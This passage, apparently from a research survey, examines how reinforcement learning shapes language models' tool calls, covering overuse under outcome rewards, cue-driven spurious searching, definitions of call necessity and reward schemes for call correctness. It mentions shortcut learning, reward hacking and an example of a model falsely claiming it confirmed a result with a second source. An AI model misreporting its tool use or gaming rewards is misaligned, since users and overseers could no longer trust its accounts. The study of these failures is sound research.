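| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 60.7 (1.5) | 10.4 (1.4) | 2.9 (1.5) |
| 7B, outcome reward | 92.3 (2.2) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (8.6) |
| 7B, with charge for calls | 92.4 (0.3) | 35.8 (2.3) | 24.2 (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 91.4 (1.0) | 23.3 (1.4) | 15.0 (1.4) |
| 32B, outcome reward | 94.1 (0.5) | 56.9 (3.2) | 54.7 (4.1) |
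| 32B, with charge for calls | 94.9 (0.1) | 59.2 (1.5) | 53.3 (1.7) |

Averaged over the three tests, the charge cut the 7B model's calls from 5.1 to 1.7 and the 32B model's from 2.8 to 1.1. Zeng and colleagues give the changes in accuracy as −1.1% and +0.9%. (The rounded scores in the table work out slightly lower for the 32B model, at 2.6 calls before the charge and a gain of 0.6 points.)

Overuse is clear on GSM8K, where the 7B model cut almost 90% of its tool calls without losing accuracy. On AIME 2025 it cut about 70%, also without losing accuracy, so many of its calls on hard problems were unnecessary too. The evidence is less clear on AIME 2024, where accuracy fell by four points as the number of calls halved.

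The objection is partly right. Tool use came with large gains on hard problems, from 10.4% to 40.0% on AIME 2024 for the 7B model, and the final models, trained further with a penalty on tool calls, kept most of the gain with far fewer calls. The experiment can't show that a model could have learned as much with few calls from the start, because the penalty was added only after outcome-only training. It also doesn't prove that the outcome reward caused the overuse, since a penalty would reduce calls regardless of what had increased them.

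Accuracy similarly levels off as models search more. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at a limit of about seven and then stayed flat, while the cost per correct response kept rising. The model also became steadily worse at declining to answer questions that had no answer.

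### What an outcome reward does to useless calls

As the formula from Cui and colleagues showed, an outcome reward favours a call only if it raises accuracy. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, worked out how fast tool use then grows or shrinks in an idealized learner. For one question, let I be the share of rollouts that call a tool, C the accuracy of those rollouts, D the accuracy of the others, and A the overall accuracy. Training raises the probability of each right rollout and lowers that of each wrong one, in proportion to how far its reward lies from A. Adding this up over the rollouts that call a tool gives

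rate of change of I = I · (C − A) = I · (1 − I) · (C − D)

The second step uses the fact that A is the weighted average of C and D. Tool use grows if rollouts with tools are right more often than rollouts without them, shrinks if they are right less often, and stays the same if C equals D.

Under this formula, tiny accuracy gains also increase tool use very slowly. Suppose half the rollouts call a tool. If the tool raises accuracy from 20% to 90%, tool use grows at a rate of 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175. If it raises accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, the rate is 0.000025, which is 7,000 times lower. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows this ratio on easy questions but leaves it very large. Zeng and colleagues are right that a call with such a small gain is optimal when the reward doesn't penalize calls, but no realistic training run would last long enough for the model to learn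 it from that question alone.

Hu and colleagues then trained an open image model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a zoom tool and a code tool. They first trained three versions by imitation, each on 2,000 examples. The same 500 examples in each set used no tool. The other 1,500 each contained one call for the first version, two or three for the second, and at least four for the third. They then trained all three versions with identical reinforcement learning, using an outcome reward, and tested them on 6,431 questions.

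| Calls per tool-using example | Questions with a call, before and after reinforcement learning | Accuracy change from having tools, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7%, 75.0% | −0.3, 0.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5%, 20.8% | −14.7, −2.9 |
| 4 or more | 50.6%, 5.4% | −20.1, −2.7 |

Training largely removed tool calls where they did serious harm, but the model kept making them where they did no harm. In that case, it ended up calling tools on three-quarters of the questions, for an average benefit of 0.02 percentage points. That average may hide questions where the tools helped and others where they hurt. Still, the three versions' final accuracies were within 1.5 points of each other, so the same reward is compatible with very different amounts of tool use.

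*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found that training image models with a zoom tool and rewarding only the final answer mainly reduced the harm done by tool calls. When the researchers added a 0.1 reward for correct answers that used the tool, the model called it more often, including on questions it could already solve.

The lack of a penalty for tool calls only partly explains these results. Without a penalty, training does not discourage harmless calls, which explains why overuse persists. But it doesn't explain why calls would increase on questions the model already gets right, as the 7B model's calls did on GSM8K, from 1.5 to 2.2.

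### How the habit reaches easy questions

Models probably overuse tools partly because of the questions they are trained on. Zeng and colleagues used an algorithm from *DAPO* (2025), a relative of GRPO that discards a question when the attempts in its group are all right or all wrong. In their main runs, each group had 16 attempts. If a model gets a question right 99% of the time, all 16 attempts are right in 85% of groups, so the algorithm usually discards the question. *Tool-R1* (2025), a system for training agents to use several tools, filters questions before training and keeps only those that the starting model answers correctly in two to eight of ten attempts. Under both methods, a model learns when to call tools mostly from questions that it often gets wrong.

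Whether the model learns to search only on those questions depends on how well it tells them apart from others. Suppose searching raises accuracy from 10% to 60% on eight of ten training questions. The other two are easy, and searching lowers accuracy on them by five points because the results distract the model. A model that searches on all ten gains an average of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 5 = 39 points. Training therefore strengthens the habit of searching on every question, including the two where it lowers accuracy. Learning to skip the search on those two would add only one more point to the average, so the pressure to tell them apart is weak.

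Something like this seems to have happened in *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trained search models on factual questions and rewarded only the answer. The model could answer 12.7% of the questions without searching at training step 100 and 24.3% at step 300, but rollouts without a search had almost disappeared by step 50. On the final tests, all three models searched on every question they could have answered from memory.

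Searching was a good policy overall. The untrained 7B model answered 29.1% of the test questions correctly without search, and the trained one answered 50.2% correctly with it. But the models also learned to keep searching after they had enough evidence. About half of all searches were redundant toward the end of training, though only 13% to 16% were on the final tests.

The imitation stage is another likely source of overuse. Feng and colleagues made their training examples by taking written solutions to mathematics problems and replacing the hand calculations with code and its output. A model trained on such examples learns to hand over its calculations before reinforcement learning begins. The effect on hard problems seems modest. Zeng and colleagues report that the original 7B model made about 1.5 calls per AIME question, compared with 2.2 after imitation, at the start of reinforcement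 learning.

Models can keep tool-use habits from earlier training. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared image models during training that rewarded only the answer. A model with no earlier tool training stayed near one call per question, while one that had first been rewarded for using tools kept making three to five calls after that reward was removed. The paper treats this as a sign of a lasting tool-based strategy rather than reward hacking, but one can't tell from the number of calls whether they were useful.

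Zeng and colleagues don't separate these influences in their experiments. They report tool calls on GSM8K for the original and final models but not for the stage in between, so the rise from 1.5 to 2.2 could come from imitation, reinforcement learning or both. They also didn't vary the difficulty of the training problems, so they didn't directly test whether training on hard problems causes overuse on easy ones.

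Zeng and colleagues' 32B model makes a general rule unlikely. After training with the same recipe, its calls per question fell from 1.0 to 0.5 on GSM8K and more than doubled on AIME, roughly as they would if it were judging well when to use tools. Its size may have helped it distinguish the two kinds of problem. But ReTool-32B, a model of the same size from the same line of work, made 2.5 calls per GSM8K question, and Zeng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

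### Planted cues

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how a habit of calling a tool spreads to questions that don't need it. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 factual questions, where web search helps, and 500 mathematics questions, which need Python if they need a tool at all. The model had both tools and was rewarded only for right answers. In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all of the factual questions and none of the mathematics questions. The three cues were a line giving "WEB_INDEX_742" as the source, the tag "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers.

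Afterwards they gave the model the same mathematics questions with and without the cue, so any difference in searching had to come from the cue. The table shows how many percentage points the cue added to the search rate on two mathematics tests, DeepMath and the easier GSM8K. The last two columns are for models trained with a penalty on unnecessary calls.

| Cue | DeepMath | GSM8K | DeepMath, with penalty | GSM8K, with penalty |
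|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source line | +19.9 | +39.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | +7.7 | +20.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Answer-marker instruction | +21.7 | +9.5 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

After the same training without a cue, these cues added at most 1.8 points. The cue-trained model searched on about 40% of school arithmetic problems when the source line was present and 1% when it was absent. Training had never rewarded a search on a mathematics question, only right answers to factual questions, all of which carried the cue. The model had learned to search partly in response to the cue.

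The reverse experiment had little effect. Yang and colleagues planted code-related cues, such as the header of a Python notebook, in the mathematics questions and looked for needless Python calls on factual ones. The cues added at most about five points, and a model trained without them showed a similar difference. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. Yang and colleagues conclude from this that a model learns a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well.

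The formula from Hu and colleagues suggests a simpler account. Searching raised accuracy on the factual questions, so training reinforced it along with whatever accompanied it. Python apparently didn't raise accuracy on the mathematics questions, so training had little to reinforce. The two accounts are hard to distinguish with only two tasks and one training run per condition.

Yang and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the code cues were simply ineffective by swapping the two sets of cues. Search cues planted in the mathematics questions still produced no meaningful increase in Python calls on factual questions. Code cues planted in the factual questions, where the model did learn to search, added at most 3.5 points of needless searching. So the wording also matters, and the model learns a cue most easily when it already suggests the tool.

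They also varied how reliably the cue went with search, using the answer-marker instruction. When all the cued training questions were factual, the cue increased searching on DeepMath by 21.7 points. When 90% or 80% were factual, the increase was about 12 points. At 70%, with mathematics problems making up the other 30%, the cue added nothing, so the shortcut disappeared without any penalty on calls. This is some of the best evidence that the mix of training questions matters. An outcome reward can teach a model not to search on a certain kind of question if training includes enough of them. However, the sharp drop between 80% and 70% rests on single runs and may occur at a different percentage for other cues.

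### A penalty from a necessity judge

The penalty in the last two columns of the table relies on a necessity judge, a second language model that labels each call as needed or not. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 Nano, which received the question, the tool and the tool's input, and assessed whether "a competent model" could answer correctly without that tool. Convenience uses such as trivial arithmetic or double-checking counted as unnecessary. Each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5 from the reward and a correct answer added 1, so two unnecessary calls cancelled the reward for a correct answer.

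The penalty nearly eliminated searching on mathematics questions, with or without the cue, while accuracy stayed about the same or improved. With the answer-marker instruction in place, GSM8K accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 81.6% for the model trained without the penalty.

Yang and colleagues report results with the penalty only for mathematics questions, which needed no search. A model that had stopped searching altogether would do just as well on them. The results therefore don't show whether the model still searched for facts it didn't know, or how accurate it remained on factual questions.

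Needed searches could still be worth making even if the judge is fairly unreliable. If a search raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, it remains worthwhile until the judge wrongly penalises it 60% of the time, when the expected penalty (0.6 × 0.5) equals the expected gain of 0.3. But such errors are likely, because the judge assesses whether a competent model would need the search, not whether the model in training does. A larger model may have memorised a fact that a 7-billion-parameter model has to look up, and the judge would then penalise a search that the smaller model needed.

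## What makes a tool call necessary

The judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment applies one standard of necessity to every model. Other researchers test the particular model without tools, weigh the gain in accuracy against the resources the call uses, or delete one call from a rollout and let the model continue. These four standards often give different results for the same call.

### Necessity fixed by the task

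Some tasks need a tool no matter which model attempts them. Lambert's examples are the question "Who is the president today?", whose answer may have changed since training ended, and a request to move and rename the papers in a folder, which requires acting on the user's computer. People or a judge can label each of these tasks once and use the label for every model.

The rules of a system can also make a call necessary. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, gives a judge instructions about systems where agents may read files and fetch web pages only through designated tools. In such a system, an agent that writes its own code to open a file has probably made an error, even if the code works.

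Fixed labels are less reliable for tasks that some models can do alone and others can't. Yang and colleagues' formal definition accounts for this by treating a tool as spurious only if the model's chance of success is no higher with it than without it. But their judge isn't given those chances, so it has to use a hypothetical competent model instead.

*Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which argues that agents should use tools only when they must, gives a more exact definition. If no model in a fixed population can reliably complete a task by reasoning alone, every model in that population needs a tool for it. This definition uses real models instead of an imaginary competent one, but a task can stop counting as one that needs a tool when a stronger model joins the population, and the definition doesn't cover tasks that only the weaker models fail.

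### Necessity relative to the model

Cheng and colleagues ran each model ten times on each question without tools, at a temperature of 0.7, which lets answers vary between runs. They counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. By this test, the share of 4,000 arithmetic problems that needed a calculator ranged from 14% for Qwen3-8B to 52% for Llama-3.2-3B, so no single set of labels could fit both models. On 817 factual questions, the share that needed a tool ranged from 26% to 31%.

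If the runs are independent, a model that answers a question correctly with probability p passes the test with probability p¹⁰. The table compares this with Zeng and colleagues' looser rule, which counted a problem as simple if at least four of eight attempts were right.

| True accuracy without tools | Chance of ten right out of ten | Chance of at least four right out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 64% |
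| 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 90% | 35% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The ten-run rule is noisy for models that are good but not perfect. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. The rule will label about 400 of them as needing a tool, although all 1,000 are equally hard for the model. A second round of testing would give the same label as the first on only 52% of the questions. Even at 99% accuracy, about one question in ten gets the label.

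Adding runs does not fix this. Cheng and colleagues say that more runs give a more conservative and robust estimate. They do make the test stricter, since a model that is right 99% of the time would pass a hundred-run version only 37% of the time. A model is equally likely to pass or fail if its accuracy is about 93% with ten runs, or 99.3% with a hundred. To get steadier labels for a chosen standard, one would have to fix the share of right answers needed to pass, say at 95%, and then add runs.

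Cheng and colleagues justify this strictness by arguing that a model that is only sometimes right may still benefit from a tool that makes it consistent. For Wang and colleagues, an agent treats a task as solvable without tools if its estimated chance of success is at least α, which can vary with the developer's tolerance for risk. These differences matter when comparing studies, because a question that a model gets right half the time almost always counts as needing a tool under the ten-run rule but usually counts as simple under Zeng and colleagues' rule.

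### A gain that exceeds the cost

A model can need help that the tool is unable to give. If it answers a question correctly 20% of the time with or without a search, the question fails the ten-run test and the search is still a waste. The third notion therefore uses the inequality that Zeng and colleagues derived from their utility. With a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one 0, a call is necessary if

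P₁ − P₀ > c

where P₁ and P₀ are the model's accuracy with and without the call, and c is the cost of the call in the same unit. If a call raises accuracy from 0.90 to 0.97, the gain is 0.07. That justifies a cost of 0.05, which leaves a net gain of 0.02, but not a cost of 0.10, which leaves a loss of 0.03. And because accuracy can't exceed 1, no tool, however good, could justify a cost of 0.10 for a model that is already right 90% of the time.

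*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured need and gain separately. The researchers asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs, once without web search and once with it, and sorted the answers into three bands of factual accuracy. Without search, 350 answers fell below the top band and so needed help. Searching moved 154 of these to a higher band, left 188 in the same band and moved 8 lower. The middle band is wide, from 0.1 to 0.9, so it may hide some smaller improvements. Of the 150 answers already in the top band, 48 got worse with search.

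The same researchers found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.94 under a hindsight policy that searched only on the 39% of questions where searching had helped. Some of that improvement is probably luck. If a tool did nothing and a model were right 85% of the time on every question, picking the better of two independent attempts would still give almost 98% accuracy. A definition based on gain therefore has to use accuracy averaged over multiple runs, because a single pair of runs can't distinguish a useful call from a lucky one.

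The rule is an application of a much older idea. Ronald Howard set it out in a 1966 paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of a piece of information is the expected profit of someone who will learn it before deciding, minus the expected profit of someone who must decide without it. For a tool call, the score of the final answer takes the place of profit:

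value of a call = average over possible results of (best expected score given that result) − (best expected score now)

Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and its lowest rival's bid anything from 0 to 2. With no further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would raise that to 28/96, and learning the rival's bid would raise it to 54/96, so the first fact is worth 1/96 and the second 27/96. The rival's bid is only twice as uncertain, but knowing it is worth far more because it lets the company decide whether it wins. Howard also noted that the value of perfect information is the most anyone should pay for an imperfect source, such as an accounting study or, here, a search engine.

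In one respect language models differ from Howard's company. An ideal decision maker can always ignore a useless result, so before costs the value of information is never negative. A model may be unable to ignore it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaVDR*, a study of agents that answer questions about videos, derive a bound on the harm:

risk with tool − risk without ≥ 2εδ² − Γ − ξ

Risk is the model's average prediction error (its log loss), ε is the chance that the tool's output is wrong, and δ is how much a wrong output distorts the prediction. Γ measures how much evidence the model has failed to extract from the video and the question, and ξ measures the flaws in how it uses the evidence it did extract. If the tool is unreliable and the model already has the evidence, the right-hand side is positive, so the tool must raise the risk. Zhang and colleagues add that the tool tends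 to lower the risk when much evidence is missing. This is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem, which gives only a lower bound.

In *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and a book of the same period, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald extended the idea from buying information to spending time on thought. A game-playing program, for example, has to decide whether to examine another line of play or to move. Liu's summary of part of the book, *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (1999), lists two kinds of computation that are not worth doing: those that take more time than the gain justifies, and those that can't make a difference. Both conditions apply directly to tool calls.

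Earlier, Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had considered valuing each search step as if it were the last before the move. They showed this assumption to be "untenable in general", although their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions. With tool calls, the assumption would undervalue the first search in the earlier question about the birthplace of a film's director. If a model had to answer right after finding the director's name, it would do no better than before, so the search would appear worthless and a model that followed the rule would never begin. The gain from a call has to include what the call makes possible later.

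### Removing a single call

All these tests can be applied to a question before the model attempts it, but they don't identify which calls mattered in a rollout where, say, only three of ten did. To apply the fourth notion, one removes a call and its result from a finished rollout and lets the model continue from that point. If the model does as well without the call, the call was unnecessary.

Whether a call counts as necessary depends on what information the model already had when it made the call. Wang and colleagues define solvability relative to the context so far, and note that relevant results tend to enlarge the set of tasks a model can finish alone. A search that was necessary at the start can therefore be unnecessary three calls later. It also depends on whether the model may use tools again after the call is deleted. If it may, it can repeat the deleted search, and then almost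 any repeatable call will seem unnecessary.

Zhang and colleagues apply a version of this test to chains of calls, starting with the longest chain. To identify "the person wearing blue" in a video, an agent might find the right segment, pick a frame, crop the person and run an image search. The researchers first give the model the original video and ask who the person is. If it answers correctly, they delete the whole chain. Otherwise they bypass one tool at a time, for instance asking the model to find a usable frame without first locating the segment. They also run the image search on the full frame, and if it still identifies the person, the crop was unnecessary.

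This mostly checks whether the model could have produced the call's result itself, which is slightly different from whether the answer depended on that result. A model may be unable to guess a town's population but not need it to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues check relevance separately by testing whether a group of calls found a clue that the question requires.

### Five hard cases

The table applies each notion to five kinds of call, assuming a typical evaluation that scores only the final answer.

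| Call | Label fixed by the task | Ten runs without tools | Gain against cost | Removing the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks an answer that is probably right, when an error would be serious | Depends on the labeller | Usually unnecessary | Necessary if an error is costly enough | Usually unnecessary |
| Looks up a fact that may have changed | Necessary | Unnecessary if the model's memory matches the reference answer | Necessary if a change is likely enough | Unnecessary if the fact has not changed |
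| Finds sources that the user asked for | Necessary | Unnecessary if the model knows the answer | Unnecessary if the model knows the answer | Unnecessary if the model knows the answer |
| Rules out an alternative and leaves the answer as it was | Depends on the labeller | Unnecessary if the first guess is always right | Necessary if the alternative was likely enough | Unnecessary |
| Returns the same fact as another call | Necessary, without saying how many times | Necessary, without saying how many times | Only the first is necessary | Neither is necessary |

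Howard argued that the importance of an uncertainty depends on the consequences as well as the probabilities. Suppose a model converts a drug dose correctly 99% of the time and a calculator raises that to 99.9%. The model would pass the ten-run test nine times in ten, and Yang and colleagues' judge counts double-checking as unnecessary. If every error counts the same, the gain of 0.009 is also too small to justify a tool-call penalty of 0.05. But if a wrong dose is a thousand times worse than an ordinary mistake, the gain rises to 9 on the same scale and the check is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues' rule can partly account for this by raising α for dangerous tasks, but a threshold on the model's accuracy doesn't measure whether the tool would do any better.

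For actions that are hard to undo, a good record of accuracy may not be enough to justify skipping a lookup. In an example from *From Evidence to Action* (2026), an agent may refund a charge only if the charge is a duplicate, is eligible for a refund and matches the requested amount. The agent looks up a different charge, whose details happen to match, and issues the refund. The refund may be allowed and may succeed, but nothing the agent observed supported it. By this standard, looking up the correct charge was necessary even though it would not have changed the outcome. The task sets this requirement, and measuring accuracy would not reveal it.

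**Facts that may have changed.** Ten runs of the same model can all give the same outdated answer because they rely on the same training. Comparing them with a reference answer reveals the error only if someone has updated the reference. The gain rule works if P₀ includes the chance that the fact has changed. If there is an 8% chance that a company has replaced its chief executive since training, and the model would otherwise give the right name, P₀ is 0.92. A search that is right 98% of the time then gains 0.06, which exceeds a tool-call penalty of 0.05. Most of the time the search will confirm the old name, and removing it afterwards would not change the answer, but the call was still justified by the information available beforehand.

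**Requests for sources.** When a user asks for a source, the model should search even if it already knows the answer. If success means a correct answer with a real source that supports it, the model's accuracy without tools drops to nearly zero, so the search is necessary under all four notions. An evaluation that scores only the answer will wrongly count that search as wasted. A reference written from memory can't replace the search. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that better-written text gives no more reason to believe a claim unless a new observation supports it. By the same argument, a search doesn't justify a claim unless its results bear on it.

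**Ruling out an alternative.** Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to a missing file as the cause of a program crash and 20% to a permission setting, then runs a command that shows which it is. In 80% of cases, the command confirms the first guess, so removing the call from one of those rollouts leaves the answer unchanged and makes the call look useless. But before the command ran, it was expected to raise accuracy from 80% to 100%. A call's value is an average over all the results it could return, so a removal test must also average over many such cases. If no possible result would change the answer, the call can't improve accuracy, though it may still help a user who wants to know how certain the answer is.

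*Before Agents Decide* (2026) makes the general case for such calls. Turning over a whole Rubik's cube does nothing to solve it, but it shows a hidden face. The paper argues that agents should judge whether their evidence is ready before they answer, because otherwise they can give a polished answer without having seen what the decision required.

If two searches both return the director's birthplace, the model can still answer correctly when either one is removed, but not when both are. A penalty on every call that fails the removal test would punish both searches and might teach the model to make neither. Measuring the gain from each call in order avoids this. The first search might raise accuracy from 20% to 90%, a gain of 0.70, and the second then adds nothing. Testing the pair together before testing each search separately, as Zhang and colleagues do with chains, also shows that at least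 one search has to stay.

Calls can also be worth more together than separately. In Howard's bidding problem, the two facts are worth 29/96 together, but their separate values add up to only 28/96. In the film director example, nearly all the value comes from having both searches. So we can't assign each call in a rollout a fixed value independent of the others.

The gain rule handles these cases best, but only when the scoring counts serious errors, missing sources and unsupported actions. It is also the hardest to apply because, as Wu and colleagues point out, estimating gain requires predicting what the tool will return, while estimating need requires only the model and the task. This is a practical reason to settle for the model-relative notion, at least as a first filter.

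### Should necessity depend on the model?

The main argument for model-relative necessity is that fixed labels give some models the wrong training signal. Labels suited to Qwen3-8B would discourage Llama-3.2-3B from using a calculator on many problems it gets wrong without one, while labels suited to the Llama model would not penalize needless calls by the Qwen model.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that a model should use an external tool if and only if it can't resolve the remaining uncertainty by reasoning. They say this matters for more than efficiency, because a model that keeps delegating tasks it could do itself will not get better at them. When a tool reliably supplies the right answer, training rewards the call, and the model doesn't practice the reasoning that would have produced the answer.

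They offer this as an argument and report no experiment, and results described earlier count against its strongest version. By the end of training, DeepEyes zoomed in on nearly every question, but it had also become more accurate without the zoom tool. Tang and colleagues' search model became able to answer more questions from memory, even though it searched on almost every question. Heavy tool use didn't prevent either model from improving. It may have slowed them down, but testing that would require a comparison with models trained to call less. The argument also applies only while a model is learning, so it isn't a reason to avoid calls in a deployed model whose weights no longer change.

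A second objection is that reasoning also takes time and compute. Suppose a model can reliably multiply two eight-digit numbers by writing out several hundred tokens of working. Under Wang and colleagues' criterion it should do so, even if a calculator would return the product faster and with less compute. Under the gain rule it should use the calculator, provided the rule counts the time and compute spent on the extra reasoning. Wang and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their position fits best when the aim is to develop the model's intelligence rather than to optimise control or speed. They reject treating a tool call as one more action to optimise for reward, because it lets agents overuse tools as long as they succeed. That problem arises only if the reward ignores the time and compute that actions use.

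The criterion is also hard for a model to follow, because the model has to estimate its own chance of success before it acts. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a study of how to change tool decisions from inside a model, observes that the position paper draws the boundary but offers no way to correct a model that misjudges it. Cheng and colleagues found that models' tool calls often do not match their needs.

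Finally, model-relative labels become outdated as the model learns. A question that needed a search at the start of training may not need one a few hundred steps later, but a reward based on the old label would still encourage the search. Zhang and colleagues address this during reinforcement learning by repeating their tests at every iteration with the current model. They don't repeat the tests for the earlier imitation examples, which reflect what the untrained model could do.

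Refreshing labels takes a lot of compute. Ten runs on each of Cheng and colleagues' 4,000 arithmetic problems add up to 40,000 for one model at one moment. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring imitation data to each model soon takes too many resources, and suggest training models to defer to tools on tasks that no model can do alone. This returns to labels fixed by the task, which stay valid longer but are less precise. The lost precision doesn't matter for today's exchange rate, which every model has to look up. But when one model remembers a fact and another doesn't, only a recent test of the model in question can show whether it needs to search.

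## What makes a tool call correct and honestly reported

A model that is right to call a tool may still pick the wrong one, send the wrong request, ignore the result or give the user a false account of what it did. A reward based on a single check can easily leave some of these faults unpenalized.

### Six layers of correctness

Suppose a user asks how many yen 250 euros will buy today. The model has one tool for current exchange rates and another for monthly averages. Each attempt in the table goes wrong at only one layer.

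| Layer | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Right tool | The model looks up last month's average rate, uses it and tells the user it is a monthly average. |
| Valid format | The model chooses the right tool and arguments but leaves out a closing bracket, so the harness can't read the request. It tells the user that the lookup failed. |
| Right arguments | The model requests the rate for the wrong day, uses it and tells the user which day it comes from. |
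| Successful execution | The request is right, but the exchange-rate service is down. The model tells the user so. |
| Result used | The lookup returns today's rate, but the model answers with an older rate from memory and says it did. |
| Truthful report | The lookup returns today's rate and the model uses it, but it claims to have confirmed the rate with a second source. |

An early failure can prevent the later steps, since a request that the harness can't read never runs. Execution differs from the other layers because a failure may be the service's fault. If training penalises a model for outages, the model may learn to avoid the tool, much as Su and colleagues' image model stopped using its tools when early calls kept failing.

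In the last row, the user gets the right number of yen, so a test that scores only answers would pass the response. But the user has more confidence in the number than the evidence supports.

None of the six layers covers whether the call was needed. A model that uses a calculator to find 10% of 250 and accurately reports the result, 25, has made a correct but unnecessary call. If the user asks about yen and the model looks up the euro's rate against the dollar, a call was necessary but the model made the wrong one. Rewarding correct calls therefore doesn't discourage overuse, and a model rewarded only for making necessary calls may still make them incorrectly.

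### How tests score a call

The easiest check to run compares the model's call with a reference call. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of this kind, gives a model a request and descriptions of the available functions, then checks the call it writes. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses the leaderboard to test agents, describes the matching method. Software parses the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments and their values. The arguments can then appear in a different order or with different spacing, but their types must be correct. If a function expects a number, 250 passes but "250" fails because the quotation marks make it text.

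The leaderboard's tasks include single calls, several calls at once and choices among several functions, in Python, Java and JavaScript. According to *TinyLLM* (2025), a study of small models as agents, the leaderboard also includes multi-turn conversations and reports whether calls can be executed. Running a call reveals problems that a check of its structure may miss, such as a path to a file that doesn't exist. But a request for the wrong currency runs without error, so successful execution doesn't show that the arguments were right.

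A third method checks the final state. τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated customers, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one that correct handling would have produced. The agent can reach that state through any sequence of calls. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a broader move from checking single calls to checking whether the whole task succeeded. But calls that only read data don't change the final state, so an agent can look up the same record five times and still pass.

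These three methods mostly cover the first four layers. T-Eval, another test that *TinyLLM* describes, goes further by separately scoring steps such as planning, understanding and review. A model can still misreport a result it understands, so checking the last layer means comparing what the model tells the user with what its tools did.

The Berkeley leaderboard also includes questions where all the available functions are irrelevant, so the model should call none of them. Even the top models that Zeng and colleagues tested made a useless call on about one in five of these questions.

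This test measures whether a model recognises an unsuitable tool, which is easier than recognising an unneeded one. A model could pass every question and still use a calculator to find 10% of 250 whenever one is available. A model that never calls tools would also get a perfect score, so the result is informative only alongside tasks that require calls. When2Call, a 2025 test that the survey describes, also lets the model ask the user a follow-up question.

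### One reference, several valid routes

Developers can turn reference matching into a training reward, which lets them train a model without running any tools. *SpaceTools* (2025), a study of models that use tools for spatial reasoning, tried this as a baseline for its own method. The researchers collected rollouts from Claude and split each one into single turns. At each turn where Claude had called a tool, the model in training received a reward of 1 if its call had the proper format and exactly the same tool name and arguments as Claude's, and 0 otherwise.

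Many tasks have more than one good next step. To find out who directed a film, a model could search for the title with the word "director" or search for the whole question. Both searches would probably work, but only the one that matches the reference earns the reward. If a question requires two unrelated facts, a model that looks up the second one first earns nothing for that turn, even though it needs both.

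GRPO then penalises the valid alternatives. Suppose four rollouts make equally good searches, but only one matches the reference. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives the matching rollout an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes the other three searches less likely because Claude worded its search differently.

Exact matching can also teach a model to make unnecessary calls. If Claude used a tool to check a sum it could have done reliably on its own, the model being trained earns 1 for copying the check and 0 for skipping it. The reference records what one model did on one attempt, which may not be what another model needs. Listing several acceptable calls would reduce the problem with wording and order, but it would discourage needless calls only if the list included making no call.

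### Partial credit in ToolRL

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, compared a range of rewards for tool use. They argue that checking only the final answer gives too little feedback when a model may call several tools with different arguments. Their own design scores the parts of a call separately. *ToolSample* (2025), a later study that builds on this design, lists four terms, which combine as follows:

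reward = format + rescaled (names + keys + values)

The format term is 1 if the response contains the required parts in the required order and 0 otherwise. The names term checks the tools the model called against those in the reference. The keys term compares argument names, such as "from currency" and "to currency", and counts only if the tool is right. The values term gives a point for each argument whose content matches. The method rescales the sum of the last three terms to a fixed range before adding the format term.

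Suppose the reference call uses the exchange-rate tool to convert from euros to yen. A perfect match scores 1 for the name, 1 for the keys and 2 for the values, for a total of 4 before rescaling. A call that converts from euros to dollars scores 3, and a call to a weather tool scores 0.

*MATCH* (2026), another study of tool training, contrasts this reward with Tool-N1's all-or-nothing reward. It also describes Tool-Zero, which changes how strictly it scores the parts of a call as training proceeds. Partial credit helps most when a model is still poor at calling tools. Even if no rollout in a group gets the whole call right, a call with one wrong argument scores higher than a call to the wrong tool, which gives GRPO a training signal.

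However, the number of matching parts doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. Suppose a refund call specifies an amount, a currency, an account and a reason, and only the account is wrong. The call scores 5 out of 6, even though the money goes to the wrong person. If the other three rollouts in the group called the wrong tool, this rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, so training makes the misdirected refund more likely. This may help the model learn the right call, but only if a later rollout uses the right account and scores higher.

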